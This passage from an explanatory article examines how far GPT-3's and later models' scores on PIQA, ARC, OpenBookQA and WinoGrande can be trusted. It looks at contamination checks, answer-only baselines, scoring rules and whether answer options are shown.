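PIQA again stands out from OpenBookQA and WinoGrande. Meta counted 55% of its questions as contaminated and estimated a gain of 8.1 points, which implies that the model scored about 15 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, compared with 10.6 for GPT-3. A high rate of overlap doesn't always come with a large gain. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, Meta counted 52% of the questions as contaminated but estimated a gain of only 0.8 points for the same model.

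Meta's estimates may be too high, because its researchers set the threshold for each benchmark at the value that gave the largest significant gain. Singh and colleagues, who proposed choosing definitions by their effect on scores, warn that a careless search can select easy questions. The Llama 3 gains, like the difference found in the GPT-3 check, could therefore come from contamination or from easier questions.

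The estimated gain on PIQA was nearly the same for all three Llama 3 models: 8.5 points with 8 billion parameters, 7.9 with 70 billion and 8.1 with 405 billion. This matches what OpenAI saw in its smaller model. It somewhat favours the easier-questions explanation, because memorisation would probably have helped the largest Llama 3 model more, as it reproduced about four times as much training text as the smallest.

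### How far overlap checks can be trusted

Recent counts of overlap with PIQA depend heavily on how a match is defined and which training data is searched. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied GPT-3's 13-word rule to text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and flagged only two PIQA questions. *FLUX* (2026) reports finding seven documents that overlapped with PIQA in a search for exact and near-exact matches across 62 million documents, or about 60 billion tokens.

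By contrast, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) counted any document that shared a single run of ten words or tokens with a benchmark. In REWIRE, a collection of synthetic training text, it flagged about 1,900 documents per billion tokens, 38% of them because of PIQA. This rate of PIQA matches is roughly 6,000 times the rate in *FLUX*. Both the collections and the definitions of a match differ, and one common phrase in a PIQA question can match many documents.

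The results of a contamination check also depend on which part of the question researchers search for. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search system for 46 terabytes of web text and used it to check 24 benchmarks. For question-answering benchmarks, they searched only for the question, because answers can be very short. On PIQA, this search would cover the goal but miss a copied solution, and Singh and colleagues found that overlap in the solution mattered most.

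Some researchers test the model instead of searching its training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, compared both approaches on 513 questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. A web search for matching text flagged 13.8% of the questions. They then hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked six models to fill it in, which flagged 72.5% on average. The second figure probably overestimates memorisation, since a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that no single method is enough.

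Word matching also misses text that has the same meaning in different words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, states that the developers' scan cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a further search that compares texts by meaning, but its developers ran it only on the fine-tuning data, not on the much larger main training data.

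Singh and colleagues tried searching by meaning in a small pilot but missed many of the relevant texts. They also point out that such a search makes it harder to separate a leaked question from text that teaches the knowledge needed to answer it. This is a particular problem for PIQA, because a model can legitimately learn about sealant from a web page on how to seal wood, even if a crowd worker copied a PIQA answer from that page.

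## What later tests showed about these scores

Later tests suggest that GPT-3's PIQA score may overstate its grasp of physical situations and that its ARC Challenge score may understate its knowledge of science. In 2022, researchers found that a similar model picked the right PIQA solution 73% of the time even when they left out the goal. That year, a model built from GPT-3's weights scored almost 20 points higher on ARC Challenge when given all the options together.

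### Whether text can teach physical knowledge

Bisk and colleagues built PIQA to support their view that learning about the world from language alone is limiting. People rarely write down obvious facts, such as that a toothpick is bad for applying eyeshadow, so a model trained on text may never encounter them. RoBERTa, the previous record holder, had gaps of this kind. When two solutions differed by one word, it chose correctly 90% of the time when the word was "spoon" and 75% when it was "water", but it scored close to chance on "before", "after", "top" and "bottom". For example, it gave the wrong answer when asked whether to push a straw through a strawberry from the top or the bottom to remove the stem.

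Bisk and colleagues expected web-trained models to outperform people on PIQA eventually, but wrote that matching people by heavy fine-tuning on similar data was "not the point". They thought knowledge should come from interaction with the world. GPT-3 was a harder case for this view because it set its PIQA record without such fine-tuning.

In 2020 Bisk and another group of researchers also argued that continuing to expand hardware and data "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted this in the GPT-3 paper and replied that the path was "still promising". They cited GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where it beat the previous record by 8 points zero-shot and 18 points few-shot.

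In "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", GPT-3's developers were more cautious about physical knowledge. They had informally noticed that GPT-3 struggled with "common sense physics" despite its PIQA score, on questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" They also wrote that language models lack experience of video and physical interaction, and that training on prediction alone would probably reach its limits. The two groups therefore disagreed less about physical knowledge than about how much larger models could still improve.

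### Testing GPT-3 with unfinished stories

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, gave GPT-3 short, unfinished stories and judged its continuations. In one story, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw. It did better with a story in which someone stirs lemonade with a cookie, predicting that the cookie would crumble and make the drink cloudy.

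In August 2020, Marcus and Davis had GPT-3 continue stories they had designed to be difficult. Of 157 runs, they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, meaning nearly right or barely possible. These figures do not measure how often GPT-3 makes such mistakes, because Marcus and Davis first tried the stories on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game continued sensibly. They also included near-duplicates. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and warned other researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark.

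The examples still show that a model with a high PIQA score can write physical nonsense. PIQA only required GPT-3 to rank a sound solution above a flawed one, while these examples required it to write a sensible continuation.

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) repeated the exercise in June 2022 with a newer version of the model. The blogger Scott Alexander had retested six stories that GPT-3 failed in 2020, and the newer version got four right. Davis and Marcus objected that retesting only past failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. They ran 80 examples and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate rose from 45% to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. The newer version went off topic less often, but it also made new mistakes. In one example, two of six frogs left a log and three joined. GPT-3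 correctly counted seven in 2020, but the newer version counted five.

### Answering PIQA without the goal

An answer-only baseline tests how much a model's accuracy depends on the question. Researchers score the options as usual but leave out the question. If neither option is more plausible on its own, accuracy should be close to chance.

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2022), Li, Kuncoro and colleagues ran this test on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and on five smaller models trained on the same data. They scored answers by average log-probability per token, as Brown and colleagues had for PIQA. On WinoGrande, they removed everything before the noun that fills the gap. The results below are zero-shot accuracy in per cent.

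| Parameters | PIQA, answers only | PIQA, with goal | WinoGrande, answers only | WinoGrande, full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 60.2 | 62.6 | 48.5 | 51.3 |
| 117 million | 62.1 | 65.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| 417 million | 65.9 | 70.9 | 49.9 | 52.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 68.4 | 74.4 | 49.7 | 58.1 |
| 7.1 billion | 70.0 | 77.4 | 52.4 | 64.6 |
| 280 billion | 73.2 | 80.5 | 50.8 | 71.1 |

Without the goals, Gopher scored 23 points above chance on PIQA, only 7 points below its normal score. On WinoGrande, it scored at chance without the beginning of the sentence and 20 points higher with it. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), found a similar contrast in a different model with 7 billion parameters. Given only the answers, that model beat chance by more than 21 points on PIQA but stayed near chance on WinoGrande.

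Increasing model size from 7.1 billion to 280 billion parameters also affected the two benchmarks differently. Accuracy on PIQA rose by 3.1 points with the goal and 3.2 points without it, so the benefit of including the goal barely changed. On WinoGrande, the benefit of including the full sentence grew from 12 to 20 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that models can exploit superficial cues in PIQA instead of reasoning about the goal. Knowledge of objects is another possible explanation, because some solutions are physically absurd whatever the goal. For example, a model needs some knowledge of tin cans to reject the advice to blow into one and tie it with a rubber band, even if it isn't given the goal of making a pillow. The 73.2% result therefore probably reflects both knowledge of objects and sensitivity to wording, and the test cannot separate them. The result does show that most PIQA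 questions require less matching of solutions to goals than their format suggests.

Li and colleagues did not test GPT-3, but its zero-shot scores were within a point of Gopher's on PIQA and WinoGrande, so its answer-only scores may well have been similar.

### How much the scoring rule matters

On the science benchmarks, Holtzman and colleagues ran an answer-only test on GPT-3 and compared three ways of scoring the answers when the question was included. All results are zero-shot, and the ratio uses their task-specific neutral prompts.

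| Benchmark | Answers only | Raw probability | Average per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |

GPT-3 did worse than random guessing on ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA when given only the answer choices, so it could not have reached its normal scores by picking the most likely phrase. On OpenBookQA, the correct answer was usually a less common phrase than at least one of the wrong ones, which explains why the ratio helped so much.

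No scoring rule was best on every benchmark. The ratio raised GPT-3's OpenBookQA score by 25 points over raw probability but lowered its ARC Easy score by 10. Part of GPT-3's apparent weakness on ARC Easy in 2020 may therefore have come from the ratio.

Li and colleagues measured the same kind of sensitivity on PIQA with a 7-billion-parameter model. They varied the scoring rule, added labels for the question and answer, turned questions into statements, and scored either the answer alone or the question and answer together. Accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA, but only from 59.7% to 62.0% on WinoGrande. The 16-point PIQA range is about as large as the zero-shot gain between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models. Li and colleagues did not try every combination, so the full range may be wider.

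The scoring rule made the biggest difference. Li and colleagues recommend either reporting the answer-only score beside the normal one or using the ratio.

### Showing all the options together

GPT-3 scored each answer option without seeing the others, unlike a person taking a science exam. This makes questions that ask for a comparison especially hard. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" as one of the options. A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to classify the questions and estimated that 31% of ARC Challenge and 21% of ARC Easy are hard to answer one option at a time.

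The alternative is to list the options in the input with letters and compare the probabilities of the letters. The model can then compare the options, and the length and wording of an answer no longer affect its score directly. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) tested both formats on Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on code. These are Codex's few-shot scores.

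| Benchmark | Options hidden | Options shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 87.8 | 94.7 | +6.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 66.6 | 86.1 | +19.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 71.2 | 87.0 | +15.8 |
| PIQA | 86.1 | 84.5 | −1.6 |
| WinoGrande | 75.5 | 72.1 | −3.4 |

The comparison gives the hidden format an advantage, because Robinson and colleagues tried three scoring rules for it and kept the highest result on each benchmark. Showing the options still helped greatly on ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA. Without fine-tuning on either benchmark, Codex with visible options matched UnifiedQA's 2020 record on OpenBookQA to within 0.2 points and beat UnifiedQA's ARC Challenge record by almost 8 points.

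Listing the options by letter did not help on PIQA or WinoGrande. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some PIQA solutions are so long that the model has trouble connecting them with their letters, and that many PIQA questions already read naturally as text to complete. WinoGrande's options are short, so their wording distorts the scores less. Hiding the options from GPT-3 therefore probably lowered its PIQA score only a little, but could have lowered its scores on the science questions more.

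GPT-3 would not necessarily have done better on ARC Challenge if Brown and colleagues had listed the options. When Robinson and colleagues listed them for GPT-3 on OpenBookQA, its score fell from 57.4% with the ratio to 41.4%. GPT-3 was poor at linking letters to answers. When they gave it the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, it chose A. When they reversed the order, it still chose A, which now stood for French beans.

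*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) helps explain why showing a model the answer options does not guarantee a better result. Competition from other wordings can change the model's choice only if the total probability of all unlisted text is at least as large as the gap between the two leading options. If the leading options had probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20 and unlisted text had 0.15, for example, other wordings could not have caused a mistake. Listing the options reduces this competition, but the model still has to give the right letter the highest probability.

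GPT-3's 51.5% on ARC Challenge depends on the test format as well as the model, so it is a poor estimate of how much science GPT-3 had learned. Robinson and colleagues state that Codex's extra training was on Python files alone, which would have taught it little school science. If so, Codex's 86.1% suggests that GPT-3 had learned considerably more than its own score showed. The format also explains part of GPT-3's 27-point deficit against UnifiedQA, whose input included all the answer options.

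The format matters just as much when comparing GPT-3 with later models. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B. Borchmann tested both models in both formats and concluded that Meta had switched from hidden to visible options between the two reports. Llama 2 scored 57.4% with hidden options and 79.6% with visible ones, while Llama 3 scored 64.2% and 91.3%. The gain within a single format was therefore 7 to 12 points, compared with more than 35 between Meta's reported scores. GPT-3's 51.5% should be compared with the hidden-option scores of 57.4% and 64.2%, not with the 92.9%.

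### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, UNICORN, a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 90.1% on PIQA, beating GPT-3's record. Li and colleagues report that it also scored 91.3% on WinoGrande. Both results are within 5 points of the human scores.

Researchers still use likelihood scoring, mainly for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (October 2026) used the same per-token average on PIQA's development questions as Brown and colleagues had six years earlier. *Think Twice* (October 2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares them under identical conditions with more than a dozen open base models, most of which have between 4 and 12 billion parameters.

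| Benchmark | GPT-3, zero-shot (2020) | Typical range for small base models (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 81.0 | 76–82 |
| ARC Easy | 68.8 | 66–85 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.4 | 38–60 |
| OpenBookQA | 57.6 | 40–47 |
| WinoGrande | 70.2 | 61–71 |

The best of these models match GPT-3 on PIQA and WinoGrande with less than a tenth of its parameters, and several beat it on ARC. Their much lower scores on OpenBookQA are probably an effect of the scoring method, since GPT-3 got 43.8% when answers were scored by average likelihood per token, in the middle of the newer models' range. The ARC Challenge scores also appear to come from tests that didn't show the models the answer options, since Borchmann measured 54% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in that format and 75% with the options shown.

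Other recent results are much higher. In April 2026, *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* reported that Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, scored 90.6% zero-shot on 500 ARC Challenge questions. That score is typical of tests that show the model the answer options. The same evaluation gave Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, only 27.4%, barely above chance. This low score may reflect trouble extracting the model's answers more than a lack of knowledge.

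*Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday physical knowledge in 141 language varieties, while PIQA's questions are only in English. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote the new benchmark by hand. One part has questions written separately for each language, and more than half of them involve local foods, customs or other cultural details. The other part translates less culture-bound questions into 131 varieties, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on the same questions across languages.

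The best models do well on average. An undated LLM Stats leaderboard for *Global PIQA*, covering 11 models, lists 93.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 92.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 89.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus. But on the translated questions, *Global PIQA* reports accuracy gaps of up to 68% between languages, with weaker results in languages that have fewer digital resources.

These gaps are relevant to the dispute about learning from text but do not settle it. The physical facts are the same in every language, so a model that answers a question correctly in English but not in another language has the relevant knowledge in some form. It may not understand the translated question, or its knowledge may be tied to the English wording it learned from.
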